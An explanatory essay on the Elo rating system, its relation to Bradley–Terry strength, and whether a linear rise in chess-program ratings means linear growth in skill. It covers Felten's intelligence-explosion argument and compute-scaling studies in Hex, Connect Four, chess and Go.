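# Why a steady rise in Elo ratings need not mean a steady rise in skill

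## How an Elo rating is calculated and what it predicts

The Elo rating system gives every player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and strong amateur chess player, began work on it in 1959 for the United States Chess Federation, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Football associations, video-game companies and people who rank AI models have since started using it.

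Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points a year for forty years, or 2,000 points in total. Whether its skill grew by the same amount every year depends on what a rating point measures. Chess organisers treat all points alike when they average ratings. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of chess play, gave an example in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) of a ten-player tournament whose average rating is three points short of the next category. The tournament can close the gap if its weakest player rises from 2210 to 2240 or if its strongest rises from 2610 to 2640, although the second gain seems harder.

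### The formula and the update rule

A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the player should get, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For player A against player B, with ratings Ra and Rb, it is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings make the exponent zero, so E is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The table below also shows the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance of rain corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

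| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The first 100 points of advantage add 14 percentage points to the expected score, while the step from 400 to 800 adds only 8. The odds behave more regularly: every 400 points multiplies them by ten. The program that gains 50 points a year should score 57% against its own version of the year before, and it should do so every year. (The formula does not separate wins from draws. A score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.)

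After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to how far the result departed from the expected score:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score, and K is a constant that limits how much one game can change a rating. Suppose a player rated 1600 plays one rated 1800, with K at 20 for both. Her expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If she wins, she gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or 15.2 points, and her opponent loses the same number, which leaves them near 1615 and 1785. If she draws, she gains 5.2 points, and if she loses, she loses 4.8. If the ratings are right and there are no draws, she wins 24 games in 100 and loses 76, so her gains (24 × 15.2) equal her losses (76 × 4.8). If she is better than a 1600 player, her gains exceed her losses and her rating rises until the two balance.

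FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set K at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for players who have stayed under 2400 and 10 for those who have ever reached 2400, so a beginner's rating changes quickly and a grandmaster's slowly. For players below 2650, a rating difference of more than 400 points counts as 400. Elo considered ratings imprecise, and compared rating a player to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a yardstick on a swaying rope, a remark that Regan repeats in his notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024).

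### Elo's model of a player

The formula above came later than the idea behind it. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, started from the observation that players have good days and bad days. In his model, a player's performance in each game is their skill plus a random deviation, and the player who performs better wins. The deviations follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Elo assumed that they have the same spread for every player and set the standard deviation at 200 points, which means that about two-thirds of a player's performances fall within 200 points of their average.

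Both players' performances vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. A player rated 200 points higher is therefore expected to perform 200/283, or about 0.71, standard deviations better. On a bell curve, this lead gives the player a 76% chance of outperforming the opponent.

A rating point in Elo's model is one two-hundredth of the typical variation in a player's own play. Equal rating gains are equal skill gains by assumption, because the model has no other unit of skill. Elo called performance in a single game an abstraction that nobody can measure objectively, and his basic assumption was that performances are normally distributed "when evaluated on an appropriate scale". He reported that extensive investigation supported this assumption. But he also wrote that, without some independent way of rating players, one can test a set of ratings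 only for consistency with itself. Such tests can show that the predicted scores are accurate, but not that 200 points at the top of the scale represents the same difference in skill as 200 points at the bottom.

Suppose a novice's games vary by 8 units on some independent measure of the quality of play, and a grandmaster's by 2. A 200-point rating difference would then correspond to 8 units among novices and 2 among grandmasters, yet every prediction within each group could still be right.

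Elo did consider players with unequal spreads. He calculated that if one player's spread is twice the other's, the spread of the difference between their performances is 1.49 times their average spread, compared with 1.41 times for players with equal spreads. That barely changes the predicted score, so it is a good defence of the predictions. But because the calculation is relative to the average of the two spreads, it does not cover a spread that shrinks steadily from the bottom of the rating scale to the top.

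### Why the bell curve gave way to the logistic

A link function is a curve that converts a difference on a hidden scale into a probability or a score. A high-jump coach uses a rough one when she estimates an athlete's chance of clearing the bar from how many centimetres it is below the athlete's usual best. Elo used the normal curve, whereas the formula with the 10 and the 400 in it uses the logistic curve.

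For most games, the choice between the normal and logistic curves hardly matters. At a gap of 200 points, the normal curve gives odds of 3.17 to 1 and the logistic curve gives 3.16 to 1 (the square root of ten), a near-match that Elo called fortuitous. At 400 points, the expected scores are 0.92 and 0.91 respectively. The curves differ much only at large gaps. At 800 points, the normal curve gives odds of about 430 to 1, while the logistic curve gives 100 to 1.

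Convenience was a major reason for choosing the logistic curve. It is a single short expression, whereas the normal curve needs a printed table or numerical integration. Elo reported in his second edition (1986) that both the American federation and FIDE had switched to the logistic when they computerised their ratings. Yet the table in FIDE's current regulations still follows the normal curve. It gives an expected score of 0.92 for a rating gap of 400 and 1.0 for any gap above 735, where the logistic would give 0.99.

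Elo also thought the logistic curve might describe big upsets better. A player's results come from tournaments of varying length and reliability, and such a mixture contains more large deviations than a single bell curve allows. But he had no decisive evidence. He sketched an experiment with four players spaced 200 points apart and calculated that after 100 games per pairing, the two curves would differ by little more than one point, which could easily be lost in random variation. Telling the curves apart would take roughly a thousand games per pairing, and he did not have that data.

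The mathematical case for the logistic curve is more recent. One standard way to improve an estimate is to adjust it in the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. With the logistic curve, the adjustment after a win is proportional to 1 − E, which is S − E in Elo's update rule. Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, proved that this method matches Elo's rule for the logistic curve and no other. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, derived the same result and added that with a normal curve, Elo's rule is a close enough approximation for practical purposes.

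None of these reasons comes from evidence about chess skill. Elo eventually called the normal assumption superfluous, because his update rule, run for long enough with any reasonable curve for converting rating gaps into expected scores, produces gaps that fit that curve. A program that scores 99% against an opponent is 798 points ahead on the logistic curve and 658 points ahead on the normal one. For a 57% score, the two curves agree to within about a point. A long scale built from many small steps therefore depends little on the choice of curve and much more on the assumption that the steps can be added together.

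### Bradley–Terry strength

An older model makes the same predictions with different numbers. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. Each player has a positive number, now known as a Bradley–Terry strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should take three points for every one that B takes. Elo's formula turns into this one in two lines:

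E/(1 − E) = 10^((Ra − Rb)/400) = 10^(Ra/400) ÷ 10^(Rb/400)

strength = 10^(R/400), so R = 400 × log10(strength), plus a constant

An Elo rating expresses a player's strength on a logarithmic scale. The gap between two ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 240 points, and even odds to a gap of 0. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and Elo derived the logistic curve from this property. If X has odds of 3 to 1 over Y, and Y has odds of 2 to 1 over Z, he assumed that X has odds of 6 to 1 over Z. Because the odds multiply, the rating gaps add. Real games do not always fit this assumption. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites matches among about 200 chess programs that are fitted poorly by the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same assumption.

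Elo also calculated what ratings would be without the logarithm. A novice's 1000 becomes 1, an expert's 2000 becomes 316, and a world champion's 2700 becomes 17,780. He observed that such ratios would not flatter most chess players. Both scales predict the same results, and people disagree about which is the natural measure of skill.

Gaining fifty points a year multiplies the forty-year program's strength by 1.33 each year, and by 100,000 over the whole period. Suppose its makers also doubled its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it runs on, every year. Its strength would then follow a power law in compute, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square room always quadruples the number of tiles needed to cover its floor. For the program, each doubling of compute multiplies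 strength by 1.33, which is the same law as "50 points per doubling."

### What kind of scale this is

Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, note that the system treats 2400 against 2200 the same as 1800 against 1600, and that if every player improved by the same amount, the differences would not change. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. Elo inherited the four-digit numbers and the 200-point classes from an earlier American system. He told Badger Chess (1982) that he kept the general features of that scale to avoid confusing people, but gave the differences a meaning they had lacked. FIFA, football's governing body, uses 600 where chess uses 400, according to *Understanding and Pushing the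 Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019). *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models through head-to-head comparisons of what they build, keeps the 400 and fixes the average rating at 1000.

We can give a single rating meaning by choosing a reference player and setting that player's rating to zero. Anyone else's rating is then 400 times the base-10 log-odds of scoring against the reference player. If the program's first version is the reference, its last version is rated 2000, which corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1. Nobody is going to play enough games to check those odds directly. They are inferred by adding up forty yearly steps, in each of which the new version is expected to score only 57% against the previous year's.

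Elo classified his system using the types of scale described in a 1946 paper by Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race show who won, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. An interval scale also lets you compare differences. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary (in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50). A ratio scale, such as weight or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

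Elo chose an interval scale, so the step from 1000 to 1200 is supposed to match the step from 2000 to 2200. Regan relies on this in his University at Buffalo notes when he counts eleven 200-point "class units" between an adult beginner and the champion. Ratios of Elo ratings are not meaningful, so a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000. Ratios of Bradley–Terry strength are meaningful, and a player with ten times an opponent's strength has ten-to-one odds of winning.

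Equal steps in Celsius can be checked independently, since a dilute gas at constant pressure expands by very nearly the same volume for each degree. Equal steps in rating are equal in the log-odds of winning, but the rating system provides no independent measurement to check them against. For the program that gains 50 points a year, the scale implies a 57% score against the previous year's version in both the second year and the fortieth. It doesn't measure how much computation or chess knowledge each year's gain took.

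## The same results drawn as a straight line or as an exponential

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion. His post, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, was about the Singularity, a predicted time when machine intelligence grows so fast that it transforms human life. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

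Felten answered with a graph showing that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line from the 1980s on, by about 50 points a year. Over the same decades, computing power had grown by about 60% a year, and chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Felten called Elo "the natural measure of chess-playing skill" and concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced "merely linear" growth in the output.

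He then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess in this respect. A machine that became many times more intelligent would then be only slightly better at designing its successor. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth over a time T is roughly T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it, and he thought the possibility alone put the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) also argued that the prediction rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

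### Felten's second scale

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. He replied a few days later in *Singularity Skepticism 3* by inventing a second scale, ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts a result from the ratio of two ratings, whereas Elo uses the difference between them. With a suitable base for the exponential, ExpElo is the same as Bradley–Terry strength.

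Suppose four programs are rated 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. Each is favored 10 to 1 over the one rated just below it, so their strengths are in the ratio 1:10:100:1,000. To predict how the 2400 program will do against the 1600 program, an Elo user subtracts the ratings to get 800 and converts that difference into odds of 100 to 1. An ExpElo user divides 1,000 by 10 and gets the same odds.

If ratings rose by 50 points a year, these programs would appear eight years apart. Each is 400 points above the last on the Elo graph, while the gains on the ExpElo graph are 9, then 90, then 900. Felten granted that the two scales are equally good mathematically and make identical predictions, even though the Elo graph is a straight line and the ExpElo graph curves steeply upwards.

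### Why game results cannot choose between the scales

Exponentiation is only one of the ways to redraw the graph. Suppose that a rating system predicts A's expected score against B as

E = F(Ra − Rb)

where F is the logistic curve or any other link function. Now replace every rating R by a new number S = g(R), where g can be any function that always rises as R rises. Two different ratings never end up at the same new number, so we can always work backwards from S to R. Write this reverse step as R = h(S), and predict with

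E = F(h(Sa) − h(Sb))

The new scale gives every pairing the same expected score as the old one, so any set of results, however large, fits both scales equally well.

The table below shows the four programs' ratings on four such scales. The squared scale divides the Elo rating by 100 and squares the result. The compressed scale takes the base-10 logarithm of the Elo rating and multiplies the result by 1,000.

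| | Elo | ExpElo | Squared | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1200 | 1 | 144 | 3079 |
| Second program | 1600 | 10 | 256 | 3204 |
| Third program | 2000 | 100 | 400 | 3301 |
| Fourth program | 2400 | 1,000 | 576 | 3380 |
| Successive gains | 400, 400, 400 | 9, 90, 900 | 112, 144, 176 | 125, 97, 79 |

Progress looks steady, rapidly accelerating, gently accelerating or slowing, depending on the column. Having the programs play more games would not show which description is right.

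The squared and compressed scales are less practical because the same gap can mean different odds at different points on the scale. On the squared scale, a gap of 176 means odds of 10 to 1 between the third and fourth programs, but a program 176 above the first would be favored over it by about 30 to 1. Elo is the only scale on which equal gaps always mean equal odds, apart from the choice of unit and zero. If we want the ratio of two numbers to equal the odds instead, we get Bradley–Terry strength. Both make predictions easy to calculate. They also both require odds to multiply along a chain of players, so games can test whether this simple formula works, but the result will be the same for either scale.

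Felten pointed out that exponentiating a quantity that grows linearly gives one that grows exponentially, and that taking the logarithm of a quantity that grows exponentially gives a straight line. He therefore asked which scale most naturally measures what we mean by intelligence at a particular task.

### The case for Elo

Felten himself chose the Elo scale for chess because it was already customary. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The United States Chess Federation sorts players into classes such as master, expert and A, each 200 points wide. Felten asked why we should switch to another scale for machines if the people who wanted to classify human players chose this one.

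Equal 200-point classes make competition equally close among beginners and among masters. Elo explained that when everyone in a tournament comes from one class, the weakest player on a good day plays about as well as the strongest on an off day, so nobody is badly outclassed. Classes of equal width on the strength scale would not keep competition equally close. A class running from 1 to 10 would include players with odds of 10 to 1 against each other, while everyone in a class running from 991 to 1,000 would be nearly equal.

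But the officials' choice is weak evidence about the natural measure of skill. According to Elo, Berkin proposed a version of ExpElo to FIDE in 1965, in which the ratio of two players' ratings equals the ratio of their expected scores. Elo's objections to it were practical and did not concern how much skill separates a novice from an expert. The numbers were cumbersome, and the correct average of several ratings was the geometric mean, which requires multiplying them together and taking a root. Ratings might also deflate over time, and the proposal had no way to control this.

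Statisticians have a better argument for the logarithm. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes Bradley and Terry's advice, from their 1952 paper, that any comparison of differences should use the logarithms of the strengths. A difference of 400 in Elo always means odds of 10 to 1, whereas a difference of 9 in strength may mean odds of 10 to 1 or almost no advantage, as the two classes above illustrate. Elo is therefore the better scale for judging two players' likely results from the difference between their numbers. Bradley and Terry's advice does not address whether equal gaps in results are equal gaps in skill.

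### The case for winning odds

The philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, wrote in a comment on Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* that Bradley–Terry models are the natural way to represent noisy contests like chess, and that Elo is inferior. He imagines each player putting tickets of their own colour into a hat. Somebody draws one ticket at random, and its colour decides the winner. The number of tickets a player puts in is their raw ability, so a player with 20 tickets has 2 to 1 odds of beating a player with 10.

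Ord objects that Elo's formula uses three arbitrary constants (the base 10, the 400 and the starting level) to turn this perfectly good number into a rating. He concludes that "linear progress in Elo is really exponential progress in the raw quantity." But a straight line stays straight whatever the values of the constants, so the dispute is about whether to take a logarithm at all.

Ord has some historical support, because Zermelo's strengths came decades before Elo's ratings. Zermelo tried his model on the New York chess tournament of 1924, scaling the players' strengths to add up to 100. But he asserted the formula without arguing for it, as Glickman notes in *Introductory note to 1928*.

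*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive the model. Good, the mathematician who predicted the intelligence explosion, derived it in 1955 from the rule that odds multiply along a chain of players, which Elo also used. Another derivation uses a sudden-death play-off, in which the first goal wins. If two teams score at random moments, one averaging three goals an hour and the other averaging one, the higher-scoring team has odds of 3 to 1 of winning.

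The play-off is the best example in support of Ord, because a team's strength there is its scoring rate, which we could measure without knowing who won. Hilton quotes a similar toy model from research on the board game Hex. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time, which is close to what the Hex researchers found for their programs. In contests like these, strength corresponds to a physical quantity, such as scoring rate or compute, so that quantity rises exponentially when strength does.

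Nobody has found anything in a chess player that corresponds to the number of tickets in the hat picture, and there may be no such quantity even in a player whose games fit the picture perfectly. Hamilton and colleagues collected derivations of the model, which they write both as a ratio of strengths and as a difference of logarithms, treating the two forms as equivalent.

The "raw" quantity also depends on what counts as one contest. Suppose two players play games in pairs, with no draws, and the first to win both games of a pair wins the match. A player with odds of 10 to 1 in a single game has odds of 100 to 1 in the match. The four programs' strengths change from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Their yearly growth in strength rises from 33% to 78%, although every program plays exactly as it did before. Their Elo gaps all double too, so equal gains remain equal. A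 quantity whose growth rate depends on the length of the match is an odd measure of raw ability, though a defender of Ord could insist on one game as an obvious unit for chess.

### The case for order alone

Both sides so far assume that chess skill is a quantity. Sami Liedes rejected this assumption in a comment on Felten's reply. He argued that we can only rank players from worse to better, and that any number attached to them is arbitrary, so its growth is no evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this is "arguably correct for chess", but he thought other tasks had a clear natural measure. His example was the error rate of an image-recognition system, which is the share of pictures it gets wrong.

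Game results do contain more than an order. If A scores 76% against B, and C scores 57% against D, then A has a larger advantage in results than C, and relabelling the players doesn't change that. Liedes has a stronger case about the step from results to skill, because we can't tell from the two percentages whether A and B also differ more than C and D in how well they understand chess.

If players never had good or bad days, the better one would win every game. Every score would be 100% or zero, so the results would rank the players completely but would not show how far apart they were. Elo gets his intervals from the inconsistency of real players. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, reports that Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, raised the same problem about tests. If every question had a sharp threshold of ability,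 the results would show only who is ahead of whom, and it seems odd that a scale should lose its intervals just when the measurement becomes perfect.

Lewis suggests that sharp thresholds may not give better measurements, because a 76% chance of success carries more information than a bare yes or no. But he adds that the chance has to reflect ability, not just noise that blurs the results.

### Where winning and skill come apart

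Lewis largely agrees with Ord about games. He accepts that Bradley–Terry strength is a true ratio scale of winning odds, with zero for a player who always loses to everybody. More importantly, being good at a game is almost the same as being likely to win it. Chess players differ in calculation, positional judgement and knowledge of openings, but these skills ultimately matter because they affect who beats whom. Sprint times are less directly related to how good a footballer is. Running faster helps, but nobody thinks that running twice as fast makes a footballer twice as good.

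Lewis doubts the "nearly" even in chess. The best chess programs would never lose to a human, even over millions of games, yet we might hesitate to call them millions of times better. Although they do find moves that no human would, he thinks they avoid losing mainly because losing a high-level game takes a clear mistake, and they don't make any. Avoiding mistakes is a large part of being good at chess, but he is not sure it should count for almost everything.

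An unbeaten engine need not be enormously stronger than its opponents, because a draw counts as half a point. An engine that wins 94 games in 100 and draws the other 6 scores 0.97, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1, or a lead of 600 points. Odds of a million to one require a lead of 2,400 points, roughly the gap between a novice rated 1000 and the engine Stockfish, which Felten put at 3400 in 2018. On Ord's scale, Stockfish is therefore a million times as strong as the novice. This is correct as a statement about odds, provided that odds multiply over such a long chain of players, but it is hard to say what a million times as much chess skill would be.

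In another of Lewis's examples, productivity can be measured separately from the odds of being hired. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and they keep applying for the same jobs. An employer who can reliably spot differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can only spot differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's odds of being hired are therefore enormous with the first employer and close to even with the second, though the difference in productivity is the same. Similarly, the stronger player wins a tennis match more reliably than the stronger team wins a football match. This may be because tennis is better at revealing small differences, or because top tennis players are further apart in skill than top football teams. As Lewis points out, both explanations can fit the results equally well, and only evidence from outside the rating model could distinguish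 between them.

### Odds, effort and skill

When people argue about whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially, they may be making any of three claims.

On winning odds, Felten and Ord have nothing to disagree about. "Fifty points a year" and "33% more strength a year" describe the same change in odds, so neither can be evidence against the other.

Another claim is about how much effort a gain took, whether in computation, research or practice. We can use Felten's graph to assess this only if we compare it with the growth of computing power. We can also state the finding without choosing a scale of skill. Each year's programs had about 60% more computing power than the previous year's, as well as better algorithms, and scored 57% against those earlier programs. Anyone who calls that a poor return is also judging how much a 57% score is worth.

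Both Felten and Ord wanted to make a claim about skill in general. Felten had to assume that equal Elo gains are equal gains in ability, and that ability at designing machines behaves in the same way. Ord had to assume that the odds are ability itself. The results support none of these assumptions. Felten was cautious about this by *Singularity Skepticism 4*, where he wrote that measuring intelligence numerically to support claims such as "increasing exponentially" is "fraught with complexity".

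The choice of scale changes Felten's forecast, but on these figures ExpElo does not bring back the explosion. If strength rises by 33% a year while computing power rises by 60%, then strength grows roughly as the 0.61 power of computing power. If this relation replaces the logarithm in Felten's equation, intelligence grows as about T to the power 2.6, much faster than his T log T but still far slower than an exponential. Crediting part of the gain to better algorithms would lower the power further. To choose between the two equations, someone would have to measure how much faster a more intelligent machine improves its successor, which cannot be done with chess games.

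## How much more computation and strategy each further rating gain takes

People disagree about the right unit of chess skill, but arithmetic operations are easy to count, so researchers can measure how much computation a rating gain takes without first settling which scale of skill is natural. Some have trained hundreds of small programs to do this, and others have studied decades of tournament records. Most found that gaining a fixed number of rating points means multiplying computation by a fixed factor, so each gain takes far more added computation than the one before.

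### Hex on boards of different sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to link their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero is DeepMind's method for learning a board game through self-play. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is likely to win, a search program uses its output to look ahead, and training adjusts the network to suggest the better moves the search found. Jones's networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each.

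He saved 2,800 copies of the programs at different stages of training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. He set perfect play at a rating of zero, using an older program, MoHex, that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9. For each amount of training compute, he then took the best rating that any program had reached. Between random play at the bottom and perfect play at the top, the results lie close to

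rating = 510 × log10(compute) − 430 × board size − 4400

On the 9×9 board, this gives a rating of about −620 for 10^15 operations and −110 for 10^16. Ten times the compute adds 510 points (Jones rounds this to 500) anywhere on the slope. Moving to the next larger board lowers the rating by 430 points, and it takes about seven times the compute to make up the difference. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore needs 7^6, or nearly 120,000, times as much compute as on a 3×3 board.

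A larger board also widens the Elo gap between random and perfect play. Jones writes that the gap grows by 500 points per board size, but in his fitted equations it grows by only 270. The smaller figure is probably right, because it implies a gap of about 1,860 points on the 9×9 board, close to the 2,000 that Jones himself gives.

### A pool of strategies

The random-number contest that Hilton quotes comes from Jones's paper. Jones credits Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, with pointing it out to him. Each player draws random numbers, and the highest draw wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two games in three, roughly the win rate of a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute. Jones suggested that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins.

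Suppose player A draws a numbers and player B draws b numbers, all from the same distribution and with no ties. There are a + b numbers altogether, and each is equally likely to be the highest. Since a of them belong to A,

chance that A wins = a/(a + b)

The odds are a to b, so the size of a player's pool is its Bradley–Terry strength. A player with twice as many strategies as its opponent has odds of 2 to 1, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 × log10(2), or about 120 points.

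| Pool grows from | to | Strategies added | Score against the old version | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 66.7% | 120 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 66.7% | 120 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 50.2% | 1.7 |

Going from 100 to 200 strategies raises a player's rating as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second increase takes a hundred times as many new strategies. A player who finds 100 new strategies a year would therefore gain points more and more slowly. To keep a rating rising steadily, a player must find new strategies at an exponentially increasing rate.

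The model leaves open how much better the play becomes. Only the order of the numbers decides who wins, so the winning chances are the same whatever distribution the numbers come from. The expected quality of the best strategy in the pool, however, depends heavily on the distribution:

- If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 100 strategies averages 99.0 and the best of 200 averages 99.5. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds only 0.005, about a hundredth as much.
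- If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which each further step up in quality is rarer by the same factor, every doubling of the pool adds the same amount.
- If very good strategies are less rare than that, the later doubling can add more. With a tail in which doubling the quality makes a strategy four times as rare, it adds about ten times as much.

All three players would gain exactly 120 points per doubling. Even if we knew that Hex worked like this, the improvements in play behind a straight line on the rating graph could shrink, stay the same or grow.

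Jones said that, on his evidence, the match between Hex and the model could only be called serendipity. The match is also looser than "two games in three" suggests. His fitted slope is 154 points per doubling of compute, which corresponds to a score of 71%. The model would produce that score only if the pool grew by a factor of 2.4 each time the compute doubled.

### What 400 points cost in different games

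Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs with networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs.

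They also worked out how a slope on a rating graph becomes a power law. If a program's rating rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, then

rating = s × log10(compute) + a constant

strength = 10^(rating/400), which is proportional to compute^(s/400)

The power law relating strength to compute has exponent s/400, where s is the number of rating points gained per tenfold increase in compute. A gain of 400 points multiplies strength by ten and takes 10^(400/s) times the compute.

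In Connect Four and Pentago, strength grew as the 0.55 power of training compute until the programs came close to perfect play. The exponent was the same even though a Pentago player can have up to 288 possible moves and a Connect Four player at most seven. In a third game, Oware, the exponent was only 0.37. That figure is less reliable because Neumann and Gros had trouble training their largest Oware networks, which played worse than smaller ones.

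*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) used historical records of the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. Ten times the computing power went with a rating 242 points higher in chess and 246 points higher in Go. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points for the same increase. The chess exponent is about 0.61, the same as for Felten's graph.

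| Game and study | Points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Points per doubling | Compute needed for 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 510 | 1.28 | 154 | 6 times |
| Strategy-pool model | 400 | 1 | 120 | 10 times |
| Go (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 0.62 | 74 | 42 times |
| Chess (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 0.61 | 73 | 45 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 0.55 | 66 | 66 times |
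| Oware (Neumann and Gros) | 148 | 0.37 | 45 | 500 times |

The ranking is tentative because the studies measured different things. Jones counted the compute used in training, as did Neumann and Gros, and both studies gave every program the same amount of search during play. For chess, Thompson and colleagues counted the positions a program examines per second while playing. They derived their Go ratings from amateur ranks and handicap stones, so their Go exponent holds only if a rating point means the same odds of winning in Go as in chess. Training and search can replace each other, at least on 9×9 Hex boards, where Jones found that ten times as much training compute cut the search needed for the same rating by a factor of about fifteen.

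The exponents also depend on more than the game. Neumann and Gros could not explain why theirs is less than half of Jones's. They suggested that the type of game or the design of the networks might be responsible, and they expected better tuning of the training to change the exponents. When Jones rated his programs only by their games against one top program, his slope rose from 510 to 600 points.

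Suppose a chess program starts with one unit of computing power and follows the historical trend, in which each 400-point gain multiplies the computing power needed by 45. It would need 45 units to gain 400 points, about 2,000 to gain 800 and about 91,000 to gain 1,200. The program that gains 2,000 points over forty years would end up with roughly 180 million times the computing power it started with.

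### Exponential input and linear output

Thompson and colleagues reported that in chess, Go and three other fields, a linear improvement requires an exponential increase in computing power. They said this departs from economic theory, where economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs.

For chess, this contrast comes from measuring output in Elo. Measuring it in Bradley–Terry strength instead gives an ordinary power law with an exponent of 0.61.

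Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to chess, but they used the logarithm of the Elo rating itself and got an exponent of 0.05. This number depends on where the rating scale starts. For a program rated 2000, a slope of 242 points gives an exponent of about 0.05. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it to about 0.035, and subtracting 1,000 would change it to about 0.1, even though every game result stayed the same. The exponent for strength would be 0.61 in all three cases, because it depends only on rating differences.

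The paper's economic warning holds on either scale. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the computing power multiplies strength by only about 1.5. Unless the price of computing keeps falling, 400 more points will cost 45 times as much money. The contrast is also more meaningful in weather forecasting, another field the paper covers, because output there is measured as error in degrees and nobody has to choose a scale of skill. Ten times the computing power reduced the error of a three-day forecast by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

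### Where the straight line bends

The lines above run through many different programs. When a single program is given more time to think, each doubling of that time adds less to its rating. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested this with Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016. He played the engine against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then played that copy against one with half of its time, and so on through twelve halvings. At full strength, the engine searched 17.5 million positions per move and had a rating of 3302.

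Each row of this table covers a sixteenfold increase in search, or four doublings.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Total gain | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 97 | 24 |

The lowest doubling of search added 335 points and the highest only 14. Gaining 400 points would take 3.4 times the search at the average rate in the top row of the table, and about 90,000 times at the average rate in the bottom row.

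The individual steps are noisy. One doubling gained 53 points and a later one gained 108. The 14-point figure comes from 100 games, so its standard error is roughly 20 to 35 points, depending on how many games were drawn. But the fall from 899 points to 97 is too large to be explained by chance.

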